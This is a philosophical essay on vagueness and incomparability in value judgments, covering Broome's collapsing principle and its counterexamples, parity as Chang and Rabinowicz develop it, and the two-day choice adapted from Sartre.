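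Broome sides with Elson here, against his own principle. He agrees that we can't generally infer that something is F from its being definitely Fer than something else. Andorra is definitely larger than Monaco, but it isn't large. The holiday example therefore needs its own argument, which Broome bases on sharpenings. Each sharpening of "large" draws a line at some exact size, and for Elson all the countries below the line are equally good as far as size goes. If France is a borderline case, at least one sharpening puts it below the line with Ireland. The two are equally good on that sharpening, so France is not definitely better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that could be true only if no sharpening put France below the line, which would make it definitely large.

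The reply works for anyone who defines "definitely" by sharpenings, as Broome does. France is borderline because the sharpenings disagree about it, not because any single sharpening classifies it as borderline. This disagreement gives France no advantage over Ireland on a sharpening that places both below the line. Someone who rejects sharpenings could still adopt Gustafsson's weaker assumption. But a traveller who preferred borderline large countries to small ones would have a different preference from the one Elson described.

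Gustafsson considers the principle implausible and wanted to know what is wrong with it. If it excluded borderline cases by itself, Broome could not use it in an argument about vagueness, but if it is only implausible, his argument might still have "some limited cogency". In Gustafsson's counterexample, two men hope to become cavaliers. They are alike in every relevant respect, except that one is definitely not bald and the other is a borderline case of baldness, which counts against a cavalier. The borderline man is surely not the better cavalier, but it should be indeterminate whether the other man is better, because it is indeterminate whether the borderline man is bald.

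The example works only if baldness is a yes-or-no matter, like Elson's largeness. If every lost hair counted slightly against a cavalier, the man with more hair would definitely be better, and the principle would give the right answer. Carlson considered whether a one-place version of the principle could justify that answer even when baldness is a yes-or-no matter. According to this version, if y is definitely not F and it is not false that x is F, then x is Fer than y. The doubtful man would then be definitely balder than his rival, but it is supposed to be unclear whether they differ in any way that matters.

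But the one-place version has the same weakness. Suppose that one cavalier is definitely bald and the other is a borderline case, and that, given their other qualities, each is a good cavalier if and only if he is not bald. The bald man is definitely not good, and it is indeterminate whether the other is. The one-place principle implies that the borderline man is definitely better, although baldness is the only fault that could make one worse than the other and it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Henrik Andersson tried to defend the one-place principle with a similar example about narrow-minded philosophers. Gustafsson objects that the defence relies on the inference in dispute.

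### Whether the exceptions are contrived

In 2022 Broome accepted Elson's counterexample and called the others less watertight but "nevertheless effective". He no longer believes the principle is true in general, though he still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases. He now treats it as some evidence, rather than proof, that the two borderline ranges match.

Broome plays down the counterexample by calling Elson's property "highly contrived". On every sharpening, no country that isn't large is better than any other that isn't large, and he knows of no more natural property that behaves this way. But in Elson's original example, "better as a holiday destination" can also depend on food, weather and cost, provided that these are equal in the countries compared. The example needs only one vague feature that counts as a yes-or-no matter, and such features are not rare. For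 example, a health authority might give extra priority to treatments for severe illnesses without giving still more to treatments for the most severe. "Severe" is vague, so two otherwise equal treatments could stand to each other as France does to Ireland.

Broome is right that the example contains no incomparable countries. Countries somewhat larger than France are borderline better, somewhat smaller ones are borderline worse, and the two borderline ranges don't overlap. The only countries between them are exactly the same size as France and definitely equally good. The principle can therefore fail without a gap in the ordering, so its failure doesn't show that any values are incomparable.

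In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu defends the principle more ambitiously, with a test that would set aside all these counterexamples at once. We suppose that the predicate F has a completely sharp boundary and that we have fixed exactly what the names "a" and "b" refer to. If it is still indeterminate whether a is Fer than b, the vagueness is genuinely comparative. Otherwise the comparison has only inherited its vagueness from F or the names, and the principle does not apply.

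He illustrates the test with two people's scores for numerical and verbal ability. Cee scores 97 and 52, and Dee scores 75 on both. If we stipulate that a person is intelligent if and only if she scores at least 51 on each, Cee and Dee are both definitely intelligent, but it is still just as unclear which of them is more intelligent. This vagueness is genuinely comparative. By contrast, once "bald" and "tall" have sharp boundaries, nothing about the cavaliers or the sets of men remains unclear.

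Constantinescu applies this test unevenly. For Cee and Dee he fixes only who counts as intelligent, but for Alf and Beth he fixes both who counts as a good philosopher and whether rhetorical skill matters to being one. If we fixed only who counts as a good philosopher, perhaps by a minimum standard of rigour that Alf and Beth both meet, it would still be unclear whether Alf's rhetorical skill made him the better philosopher. By Constantinescu's own test, their case would then involve genuine comparative vagueness, and it would refute the restricted principle too.

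The restriction also weakens the reason for believing the principle. Broome's reason was that the slightest advantage is enough, and this does not depend on where the vagueness comes from. If being possibly ahead and definitely not behind is not enough in the cases of Alf and France, a defender of the restricted principle has to explain why it is enough when the vagueness lies in the weights.

### A principle that allows ties

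Carlson stated a weaker principle in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), and Andersson and Herlitz later defended one in *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle*. Like Broome's, it applies when x is definitely not better than y, but y is not definitely not better than x. It implies only that y is definitely *either better than x or equally good*.

This small change weakens the principle so that it holds in every counterexample, because all of them involve a possible tie. France is better than Ireland on the sharpenings that make it large and equally good on the rest, so it is definitely at least as good. This does not settle whether France is large. Likewise, Alf is better than Beth if rhetorical skill counts and equally good if it does not, and the cavalier with the full head of hair is better if his rival is bald and equally good otherwise.

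The weaker principle is still strong enough for Broome's original purpose. In the example of the philosophy and banking jobs, the $150,000 banking job is definitely incomparable with the philosophy job, while it is borderline whether the $200,000 banking job is better than the philosophy job or incomparable with it. The weaker principle implies that the $200,000 job is definitely at least as good as the philosophy job. Because it is borderline whether it is better, there is a sharpening on which it is not better, and on that sharpening the two jobs must be equally good. The $150,000 job is definitely worse than the $200,000 job, so on the same sharpening it is also worse than the philosophy job. This contradicts the assumption that the $150,000 job and the philosophy job are incomparable on every sharpening.

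If the weaker principle were well supported, Broome's argument would succeed almost unchanged. Andersson and Herlitz maintain that this principle is "at least as intuitive" as the original. They must be right in one respect. The original entails the weaker principle, so anyone convinced by the original has the same reason to accept both.

Broome sees "no independent attraction" in the weaker version, so he thinks there are no grounds for keeping it once the original is rejected. He cites Carlson as agreeing, and believes that Andersson and Herlitz's argument to the contrary is mistaken.

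Broome's earlier reasons for the original principle support him. The example of the tipping scales supports the conclusion that y is better, but gives no reason to expect that y is sometimes only equally good. The Canberra prize doesn't support the weaker principle either. On some sharpenings Exe isn't greater, but he is the safe choice whether those sharpenings make the two men equal or leave them unranked. So the fact that the decision is obvious is no evidence for treating ties and gaps differently, as the weaker principle does when it allows only ties.

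The weaker principle is also very close to the conclusion Broome wanted to prove. A pair violates it only if y is ahead on some sharpenings, x is ahead on none, and at least one sharpening leaves them unranked. Someone who thinks that some careers are incomparable, and that it is vague where the incomparability begins and ends, believes there are such pairs, for example the philosophy job and the $200,000 banking job. The only reason she has been given to change her mind is the older principle, which the counterexamples refuted.

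### Not worse, therefore better

Another objection concerns the reasoning that makes either principle attractive. Economists and philosophers widely accept the Strong Pareto principle, according to which one outcome is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. People often state it with "not worse" in place of "at least as good". The two versions are equivalent when the conventional comparisons cover every pair. Otherwise, the "not worse" version is stronger, because an option can fail to be worse than another without being at least as good.

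The stronger rule leads to a cycle. Let A be a career in medicine, A+ the same career with slightly better pay, and B a career in philosophy that is incomparable with both. Three students could receive these careers in any of the following ways.

| Outcome | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

The first student does better in X than in Y, since A+ is better than A. The second has B instead of A+, and the third has A instead of B, and neither is worse off. By the rule, X is better than Y. Y is likewise better than Z, because the second student has A+ instead of A and the others are not worse off. But Z is also better than X, because the third student has A+ instead of A and again nobody is worse off, so the ranking is a cycle. This is stranger still because the three outcomes contain the same careers and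 differ only in who gets which.

Strong Pareto itself is harmless here. It doesn't rank X above Y, because B is not at least as good as A+ for the second student. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) defend Strong Pareto but reject a common argument for it, the "No Objection Argument", because that argument would also justify the stronger rule. In separate work, Hedden argues that several influential arguments rely on the stronger rule, including Broome's collapsing argument and some arguments in population ethics. He says Broome begs the question, because the rule is false if there are incomparable options, and whether such options exist is what is in dispute.

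The collapsing principle resembles the rule, with sharpenings in place of students. The rule makes an outcome better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and the principle makes an item definitely better if it is ahead on some sharpening and behind on none. Suppose a comparative has just three sharpenings, which match the three students' rankings of X, Y and Z. Each is transitive but has gaps. The first puts X above Y and leaves Z unranked, the second puts Y above Z and leaves X unranked, and the third puts Z above X and leaves Y unranked. The collapsing principle would then make X definitely better than Y, Y definitely better than Z, and Z definitely better than X. The weaker principle also fails here, because it would make each item at least as good as the next, and so all three equally good, even though the first sharpening ranks X above Y.

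Broome could reply, perhaps correctly, that no real comparative has these three sharpenings. But if his only reason is that the collapsing principle excludes them, he is repeating his answer to Carlson. This difficulty does not arise if every sharpening is a complete ordering, because "not worse" then means "at least as good" on each of them. The principle is therefore much safer for someone who already believes that there are no gaps than for someone who is undecided.

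Hedden attributes the appeal of Strong Pareto to tie-breaking, which also helps explain why Broome's scales seem so persuasive. If two careers are equal in every other way, a slightly higher salary breaks the tie. If they are unranked, as believers in incomparability think the student's careers are, there is no tie to break. The pans of a pair of scales are always either level or tilted, so scales can only illustrate comparisons in which a small advantage always makes a difference.

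The charge doesn't show that any careers are incomparable, and an opponent of gaps can accept the cycle as one more reason to doubt that there are any. The counterexamples of Carlson, Elson and Gustafsson also don't fit the student's choice very closely, because they all depend on pairs that are exactly equal on one way of settling what counts, or on a whole range of sharpenings, whereas her careers tie at only a single weight in the weighted sum. But the weighted sum gives a complete ranking at every weight, and Raz and Chang would deny that her careers have such a ranking.

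Elson himself believes that hard cases are vague. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, he argues for this without using the collapsing principle, appealing instead to how many of the puzzling features of hard cases vagueness can explain.

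## Broome's later case: degrees of betterness and the student who chooses twice

Elson's argument is about the burden of proof. Everyone has to admit that words like "better" are vague. If vagueness alone produces pairs that look just like hard cases, anyone who also believes in incomparable options needs to give a reason for adding them. Elson doesn't try to prove that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, as Broome tried to do with his collapsing argument.

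Elson uses an example to show that evaluative words are vague. Pauper, Merchant and King each give £5 a month to charity. King is rich, so giving £5 makes him stingy. Pauper is neither rich nor stingy. Merchant is borderline rich. If everything else is fixed, whether someone who gives £5 is stingy depends on whether she is rich, so Merchant must also be borderline stingy.

In comparisons, the vagueness usually comes from the weights, as in the weighted sum for the two careers. Elson points out that if the weights are vague, we can also predict where hard cases occur. If one career is at least as good in every respect, no choice of weights puts the other ahead, so each option in a hard case normally needs some advantage. Even when each has one, the comparison is often easy, because a tiny advantage in one respect may not make up for a huge disadvantage in another on any admissible weighting.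 Exact equality should be rare, since the advantages would have to balance on every sharpening.

Rankings can have real gaps. For example, we could compare runners only by their finishing places in several races and refuse to say how much any place is worth. Elson accepts that this is coherent but doubts that our values work this way. If they did, any two options with different advantages would be incomparable, and we compare such options all the time.

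In the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang replies that deciding how to trade off the parts of a value is ordinary ethical work. People who weigh the parts of justice differently hold rival views about justice, and they don't regard those views as equally admissible ways of making a word precise. She is right that disagreement about weights does not by itself establish vagueness, but Elson can still ask what incomparability explains that vague weights do not.

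He admits that he can't convincingly explain one puzzle, in which a series of apparently permissible choices leaves someone worse off than she needed to be. He doesn't think vagueness has a decisive advantage here, but Broome does, because vagueness allows one option to be better than another to a greater or lesser degree.

### Degrees of betterness

In the corresponding career example, each sharpening sets a cutoff somewhere between $60,000 and $100,000, and medicine is better than philosophy if it pays more than the cutoff. Any sharpening that makes medicine better at $70,000 also makes it better at $90,000, but a sharpening with a cutoff of $80,000 makes it better at $90,000 and not at $70,000. Medicine therefore has a stronger claim to be better than philosophy at $90,000 than at $70,000.

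In the separate layout, by contrast, medicine at 75 and medicine at 85 are both incomparable with philosophy. The job improves as the pay rises, but its standing relative to philosophy stays the same. Broome finds this odd, because we expect every rise to improve that standing. He counts it as further, but not conclusive, evidence against incomparability.

He calls the rule behind the first case greatervaluation. Under this rule, x is Fer than y if x is F on every sharpening on which y is F, and also on some sharpening on which y is not. In the example, F means "better than the philosophy job".

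Broome originally offered the rule as a general truth, but Henrik Andersson and Chang persuaded him that it isn't one. Many properties have degrees that don't come from vagueness. One colour can be redder than another even though both are red on every sharpening, and for some properties such degrees can override those that come from vagueness. Elson's holiday example also seems to refute the general rule. France is a good destination on some sharpenings of "large" and Ireland is on none, so greatervaluation implies that France is the better destination. Broome rejected the same conclusion when it followed from the collapsing principle. He now uses the rule only to explain how vagueness can give rise to degrees.

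Incomparability can have degrees too. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, treat two things as incomparable when permissible preference rankings disagree about them. If nearly all the permissible rankings put x above y, then x is "almost better" than y. They ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and find no answer. Favouring Einstein is a little easier when he is compared with Chopin, easier still with Schumann, and plainly right with Salieri. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, think that these degrees solve a well-known problem in population ethics only with serious drawbacks, but call the proposal a step forward.

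Broome anticipated that something other than vagueness might supply the missing degrees, and objected that this would require more assumptions and more theory. It requires one main assumption, that several rankings are permissible. If all of them put better-paid medical jobs above worse-paid ones, then any ranking that puts medicine at 75 above philosophy also puts medicine at 85 above it, and some may put only medicine at 85 above it. This has the same structure as greatervaluation, with permissible rankings in place of sharpenings. The argument from gradation therefore works against someone who says only that no conventional comparison holds between incomparable options, but not against Hájek and Rabinowicz.

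### Two choices on successive days

Broome relies more heavily on an example adapted from Jean-Paul Sartre. In occupied France during the Second World War, a young man could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Broome calls staying A and imagines a range of ways of leaving, from easy to very dangerous. Two of them, B3 and B4, lie in the hard zone, where neither staying nor leaving is definitely better. B3 is reasonably safe and B4 is riskier, so B3 is definitely better than B4.

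On the first day the young man can choose between A and B3, and he stays. By the next day the safer route has closed. He can now choose between A and B4, and he leaves. He ends up with B4 when he could have had B3. If all three options had been open to him at once, he definitely ought not to have chosen B4.

To ask where the young man went wrong, Broome needs a link between what is better and what we ought to do. Broome assumes that the example already counts every value at stake, including national honour and duty to a parent. When only two options are available, the young man ought to choose one if and only if it is better than the other, and he may choose an option if the other is not better. If staying is incomparable with both B3 and B4, each of his choices was definitely permissible, and it is hard to see what he did wrong.

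### Answers for a defender of incomparability

Broome once answered that the young man does nothing wrong, but his psychology may protect him. By choosing to stay, he forms an intention to look after his mother, and intentions tend to last. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it. But the young man can reconsider carefully overnight, and if leaving is permissible, nothing prevents him from changing his mind.

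Another answer comes from Chang's view that we can create reasons for ourselves by committing to something. If the student commits to his mother on the first day, staying may become better than B3, and therefore better than B4. In that case, he goes wrong when he leaves. Broome objects that even after we count all the values a person has created for himself, he may still face incomparable options. Chang also allows that people sometimes "drift" into an option without committing to it. Like Chang, Broome denies that every decision counts as a commitment, because deciding to do something is different from deciding that you ought to do it.

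Under Rabinowicz's theory, the young man may prefer A to B3 or prefer B4 to A, but not both at once. He must prefer B3 to B4, so the three preferences together would form a cycle. Broome asks why cycles are forbidden and finds none of the explanations satisfactory.

- We might try to derive the ban from facts about what is better. If he may prefer only what is better, he may have no preference between A and B3 at all, and his preferences can't guide the choice. If he may prefer anything that is not worse, all three preferences are permissible and so is the cycle.
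- We might appeal to the loss that a money pump causes. But the young man's story already contains such a loss, and we wanted to know what he did wrong to incur it.
- Rabinowicz suggests that to prefer one thing is to favour it more, which makes cycles impossible by definition. Then the young man never had cyclic preferences. Either he chose against his preferences by accident, or he changed them overnight, and it is not generally wrong to change a preference after thinking about it.

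The last objection seems the strongest. A ban on cyclic preferences restricts what the student may prefer at any one time, but he made his choices on different days.

A defender of incomparability could say that earlier choices restrict later ones, so that if you have chosen B over A+, you may not later choose A over B. Elson quotes a 2005 passage in which Chang says this about items on a par. He considers such a restriction ad hoc unless an argument supports it, since nothing similar applies when one option is better or the two are equally good.

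### One of the two choices was wrong

If the comparisons are indeterminate, Broome can give a different answer. His reasoning, with the steps filled in, is as follows.

1. On every sharpening of "better", B3 is better than B4.
2. If B3 is better than A on a given sharpening, then on that sharpening it was wrong to choose A over B3.
3. If B3 is not better than A on that sharpening, A is at least as good as B3.
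4. In that case A is better than B4 (from 1 and 3, by transitivity), so it was wrong to choose B4 over A.
5. So on every sharpening at least one of the choices was wrong, and it is definitely true that he did something wrong.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that leaving is better than staying if the chance of reaching Britain is high enough, and that the threshold ranges from 30 to 80 per cent across the admissible sharpenings. B3 offers a 75 per cent chance and B4 a 50 per cent chance. If the threshold is below 50, only the first choice was wrong, because he should have taken B3. If it is above 75, only the second was wrong. If it is between 50 and 75, both choices were wrong.

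So he definitely chose wrongly at least once, although neither choice was definitely wrong. The logic is the same as for the man of 181 centimetres.

Broome adds that permissibility comes in degrees. Staying is more permissible when the alternative is B4 than when it is B3, so the young man should be more inclined to stay on the second day. Every sharpening that permits him to stay on the first day also permits it on the second, because staying is permissible on the first day only if the threshold is at least 75, and on the second day if it is at least 50.

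Broome also says the blame can be divided between the two choices. If B3 is near the top of the hard zone, the mistake may lie largely in the first choice. Greatervaluation doesn't support this division, because a threshold of 40 makes only the first choice wrong and a threshold of 78 makes only the second wrong. Neither choice is wrong on all the sharpenings that make the other wrong. To say that the first choice was more wrong, we would have to measure how many sharpenings make it wrong, but Broome denied that we can put all degrees of truth in a single order. In a related complaint, Chang calls it controversial to assume that the options form a single series of increasing value, with matching degrees of permissibility.

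### What the answer assumes

Step 3 requires the sharpenings to have no gaps. If some sharpening leaves A unranked against both B3 and B4, neither choice was wrong on that sharpening, and it is no longer definite that he did anything wrong. The argument still works if a gap is narrow, for example if it covers only chances between 55 and 60 per cent, because B3 lies above it and B4 below it. But Broome wants the result to hold for any two journeys in the zone, however similar, so no sharpening may have a gap wide enough to contain two of them.

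Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* makes this assumption explicit. In his version of the vagueness view, there are several candidate rankings, and all of them are complete. It is therefore true on every sharpening that there is a complete ranking, although no single one is definitely correct. But the vagueness of "better" doesn't guarantee that every candidate ranking is complete, as Rabinowicz showed in his objection to the collapsing argument.

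The assumption also excludes the overlapping layout, which Broome leaves open. In that layout, suppose someone turns down medicine at 72 for philosophy, and the next day gives up philosophy for medicine at 65. Medicine that pays less than 75 is definitely not better than philosophy, so her first choice was definitely permissible. It is borderline whether philosophy is better than medicine at 65, so on some sharpening her second choice was also permissible and she did nothing wrong.

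Broome's solution therefore needs the two borderline ranges to match, but he can no longer use the collapsing principle to prove that they do. He can still argue that a match best explains the puzzle and that this is a reason to accept it, but this will persuade only someone who agrees that the young man must have gone wrong.

Even if every sharpening is complete, the result depends on how we should act when it is indeterminate which option is best. Philosophers disagree about whether each option is then permissible or only borderline permissible. Elson favours a liberal rule that permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. He argues that if someone chooses such an option, no critic can truly say of another option that she definitely ought to have chosen it instead. By this rule the young man was permitted to stay on the first day and to leave on the second. Broome reaches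 the opposite conclusion because he applies his link between "better" and "ought" to each sharpening separately, and vagueness alone doesn't require this.

### Whether he may leave on the second day

On the second morning the young man needs to know what to do. Broome's result implies that if he leaves, he will definitely have done something wrong. Elson argues, in an unpublished paper that Broome discusses, that the young man therefore ought to stay.

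Elson begins with a stronger premise than Broome's. Broome concludes that either the student ought not to have made the first choice, or he ought not to have made the second. Elson's premise is a single requirement on the combination, that he ought not to make both choices. Equivalently, he is required not to choose B4 over A if he chooses A over B3. Once the first day is over, he can no longer change his choice of A over B3. By a standard principle in the logic of "ought", if you ought to do Y if X, and X is now unalterable, you ought to do Y. So he ought not to choose B4.

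Broome accepts the premise for the sake of argument, but replies that it may stop being true after the first choice. Suppose B3 and B4 were both definitely better than staying (A). At the start, it would still seem that the student ought not to choose A over B3 and then B4 over A, since he ought to take B3 immediately. But if he wrongly stays on the first day, he plainly ought to take B4 on the second, because that is the only way left to improve on his mistake, so the requirement not to make this combination of choices no longer holds.

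This shows that Elson's argument is invalid as it stands, but not that the requirement no longer applies in the original case, where B4 is not definitely better than staying and there may be no mistake to correct. For that case, Broome relies on his sense that someone who regrets staying may reasonably leave, even at some loss, and need not be bound by a past decision between hard options.

Broome's answer therefore gives the young man only modest guidance. Before the first choice, he can see that it would be a mistake to stay now and leave later by a worse route. After staying, he has more reason to hesitate about leaving than he had the day before, but no definite duty to stay. Broome rejected the rival answers because they allow that the young man may have done nothing wrong. On Broome's own answer, he is at fault if he stays and then leaves by the worse route, though neither choice is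 forbidden when he makes it.

Chang describes a woman who chooses a career in interior design over one in investment banking, and later accepts the banking job without its year-end bonus. Chang calls the loss of the bonus "normative leakage" and considers it rationally permissible. If the best option were always obvious, she argues, we would only have to discover what our reasons require. Hard choices let us decide for ourselves which way our lives should go, and we may change direction even when we lose something by it. She thinks an account that always finds a mistake in such a change misunderstands hard choices.

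Chang's view is attractive when someone changes her life once. It is harder to accept if the person keeps switching between the two careers and each new offer is slightly worse than the last one of the same kind. Chang limits the permissible loss by requiring the options to be on a par. But if both careers get worse together, each new offer can be on a par with the person's current job while her total loss grows without limit. To prevent this, Chang would need a restriction on the whole series of choices, like the one she proposed in 2005.

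## Parity and permissible preferences: the case that hard cases are not vague

Chang's defence of the woman who changes careers depends on the two careers being on a par. If the comparison between them is vague, Broome can insist that she made a mistake somewhere. Chang therefore has to argue, against Broome, that the conventional comparisons definitely fail in such cases and, against Raz, that the careers are still comparable.

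### What parity adds to Raz's view

For Raz, two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He used the small-improvement test only as a sign of incomparability. As Rabinowicz notes, Raz allowed that this sign could be missing, because two options might be incomparable even though everything better than one was also better than the other.

Chang thinks that saying neither of two things is better and they are not equal describes the pair only by what is not true of it. She reserves "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation at all. On her view, we always compare things with respect to something, such as goodness as a career, and some comparisons fail trivially because that respect doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. Medicine and philosophy,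 by contrast, are both good as careers, and Chang thinks they are in the same neighbourhood of goodness, although neither is better and they are not equal.

Chrisoula Andreou, in the collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, argues that things on a par need not be close in value, though the word "neighbourhood" suggests that they must be. Sometimes we can only sort options into a few broad classes, and two options in the same class may then be on a par without being nearly equal. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, calls Chang's positive account of parity "sketchy", and the account does leave open how large a neighbourhood can be.

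The disagreement with Raz matters to Chang because she thinks comparisons are what make choices rational. If medicine and philosophy were incomparable, the student's choice could not rest on a comparison between them, but if they are on a par, the comparison succeeds and allows the student to choose either.

### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

In 2002 Chang offered what she calls the chaining argument for parity. It concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) sets it out roughly as follows.

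1. Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, Michelangelo is not more creative than Mozart, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an awful sculptor, because Mozart is far more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each is slightly more creative than the one before in a single respect.
4. If two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
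5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but not by any of the conventional comparisons (from 1 and 5).

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Chang finds it hard to believe that such a small difference could make a comparable pair incomparable.

Elson replies that the argument has the form of a sorites paradox. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich who wasn't already, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Each step seems undeniable because "rich" has no sharp boundary, but the conclusion is false. Step 4 may be attractive for the same reason. Suppose Raz is right about Michelangelo, and it is vague where in the series the incomparable sculptors begin. Then no single improvement will seem to make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart,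 although enough improvements together do.

Chang anticipated this objection. She answered that vagueness would undermine her argument only if Mozart and Michelangelo were themselves a borderline case of "more creative", and she argued separately that they were not. But the vagueness Elson describes is further down the series, at the edge of the incomparable zone, and Michelangelo is well inside that zone. If the edge is vague, step 4 is no more trustworthy than the claim about pounds. If it is sharp, one small improvement does end comparability, and step 4 merely denies this. Either way, Chang's argument gives a follower of Raz no reason to accept step 4.

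In a note to *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), her chapter in the same collection, Chang objects that "comparable" can be vague only if one of the relations that make things comparable is vague too. Elson can agree, since at the edge of the zone it is vague whether Mozart is more creative than a particular sculptor. It doesn't follow that it is vague how Mozart compares with Michelangelo.

Chang reports a related objection from Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2015). Any difference between two artists, however large, is made up of small differences in single respects. If no such small difference can produce incomparability, nothing can, so step 4 seems to assume what Chang wants to prove. She replies that she meant the principle only for certain cases, such as Mozart and Michelangelo, and that she can only urge readers to consider such cases for themselves.

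Elson doesn't claim to have refuted parity. We know that the argument about pounds fails because we know that a millionaire is rich, but we can't assume that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Step 2 is still useful because it shows that we can sometimes compare a composer with a sculptor, so the difference between their arts can't by itself make two artists incomparable. This falls well short of Chang's conclusion that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

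Chang also doubts that Broome can always construct the smooth scales that his arguments require. A small change may make a new consideration matter, or upset how the parts of a career fit together, so that an improvement in one respect makes the whole worse. Her argument needs only one suitable series, whereas Broome wants a conclusion about hard cases in general. Her doubt places a fair limit on his argument, but it hardly affects the student's choice, because a higher salary rarely makes a career worse.

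### Whether a decision can close the question

Chang's main argument against the vagueness account is about what happens when we settle a question arbitrarily. She takes the actor Jason Statham as a borderline case of baldness. We can see how much hair he has, so if we decide to count him as bald, there is nothing left to find out. But if someone torn between banking and interior design simply decides to count banking as the better career, she still doesn't know how the two careers compare. Chang calls what is left unresolved a "resolutional remainder" and argues that vagueness cannot explain it.

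Chang applies the argument to vagueness in the world as well as in language. Some philosophers believe that there may be no fact about whether a water droplet belongs to a cloud, however precisely we speak. Robert Williams, a leading defender of this kind of vagueness, thinks we resolve such cases by a groundless judgment call. Chang replies that we still wouldn't know which career is better after making a groundless call.

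Chang doesn't deny that evaluative words can be vague. If we add drops of Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement, it will eventually stop smelling disgusting, and where we draw the line is arbitrary. But there we are sorting things that are nearly alike. The hard cases that interest her involve things that are good in very different ways, and she thinks it seems definite that neither is better.

Defenders of vagueness have attributed the difference to what is at stake. Constantinescu and Williams, as Chang reports them, point out that a choice of career can fill us with anxiety or regret, and Williams adds that we know other sensible people might have decided differently. We don't feel such anxiety or regret about whether to call Statham bald. On this answer, both cases involve the same kind of indeterminacy, and the career choice makes us uneasy because it matters more.

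Chang replies, first, that her claim is about whether the question is still open, not about how anyone feels. She regrets having used the word "perplexity" in 2002 because it encouraged the psychological reading. Second, she offers a case in which little is at stake. A primary school teacher cannot say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, and arbitrarily chooses Timmy's over Tommy's. The teacher's decision doesn't settle which painting is more beautiful.

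The example is effective against an appeal to anxiety, but how we use a word can also be at stake. We care how much hair a man has, and "bald" is only a rough way of reporting it, so we lose nothing by making the word more precise. "Better" guides our choices. If we stipulate that banking is better, we narrow the word's meaning, and we can still ask whether to choose careers by that narrower meaning. The teacher can likewise ask which painting to admire more. Some non-evaluative words work the same way. Suppose the exact moment of a patient's death is vague. A hospital may fix a moment by rule, but his family can still ask whether the doctors were right to stop treating him then.

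Chang anticipates an answer of this kind and asks what vagueness explains if making the word precise doesn't help us choose. Vagueness still explains why learning more about the careers doesn't help, and why a small pay rise doesn't settle the choice. Her argument shows that an arbitrary sharpening gives us no new reason to choose one career, but a vagueness theorist never had to claim that it did.

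Even if the argument succeeded, it would not favour parity over Raz's view. Chang explains the remainder by saying that the careers are on a par, so anyone who declares one better says something false. That claim would be just as false if the careers were incomparable.

### What you must prefer and what you may prefer

Rabinowicz makes parity more precise by connecting value with required and permitted preferences. On his account, x is better than y if and only if you are required to prefer x, and they are equally good if and only if you are required to be indifferent. They are on a par if you may prefer either one to the other, and incomparable if you must neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

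Preferences here are dispositions to choose, not judgments about what is better. If they were such judgments, parity would permit you to judge that Mozart is the better artist when you know that he isn't. Someone who is indifferent is equally ready to choose either option, whereas someone with no preferential attitude sees reasons on both sides and cannot or will not balance them. If she has to choose, she does so with the conflict unresolved. Rabinowicz isn't sure that this state is ever the only proper one, but he suggests that the most likely examples are tragic choices, such as a mother's choice of which of her children to save.

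The table applies the account to the student's careers. M is medicine, M+ is medicine with slightly better pay, and P is philosophy.

| How M and P compare | Permissible rankings, best first | Attitudes the student may have to M and P |
|---|---|---|
| M is better | M+, M, P | She must prefer M |
| M and P are on a par | M+, M, P; or P, M+, M; or M+, then M and P level | She may prefer either or be indifferent |
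| M and P are incomparable | M+, M, with P unranked against both | She must have no preference and must not be indifferent |

M+ is above M in every ranking, so it is better than M whichever row is correct. In the parity row, M+ is above P in some rankings and below it in one, so M+ is also on a par with P. In the incomparability row, no ranking compares M+ with P. The small-improvement test gives the same result in both rows, so it cannot distinguish parity from incomparability.

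The rankings in the parity row look like sharpenings, but for Rabinowicz each one is a set of preferences that a reasonable person may have. If they disagree about M and P, nobody is required to prefer M, so it is false that M is better. If Broome's sharpenings disagree about M and P, by contrast, it is neither true nor false that M is better. The same three rankings can therefore represent either a vague comparison or a definite case of parity.

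Rabinowicz took the idea of using both requirement and permission from Joshua Gert, who represented each option by a range of permissible strengths of preference. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, argues that such ranges are incompatible with parity, and Rabinowicz agrees that they cannot represent some patterns of value. Let P+ be a slightly better version of P, and suppose that each medical career is on a par with each philosophical one. If one career is better than another only when its whole range is higher, the bottom of M+'s range is above the top of M's, and the bottom of P+'s range is above the top of P's. M and P+ are on a par, so their ranges overlap, and the top of M's range is at least as high as the bottom of P+'s. M+'s whole range is therefore above P's, which makes M+ better than P, although we supposed they were on a par. Using whole rankings instead of ranges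 avoids the problem if the student may rank the careers, from best to worst, either M+, M, P+, P or P+, P, M+, M.

The four possible attitudes are preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent and having no attitude. At least one must be permissible, which leaves fifteen combinations, many more than the three conventional relations (better, worse and equally good) plus parity. In one combination, the only permissible attitudes are preferring x and being indifferent. Rabinowicz says that x is then at least as good as y, although it is neither better than y nor equally good. This conflicts with the usual definition of "better" in terms of "at least as good as".

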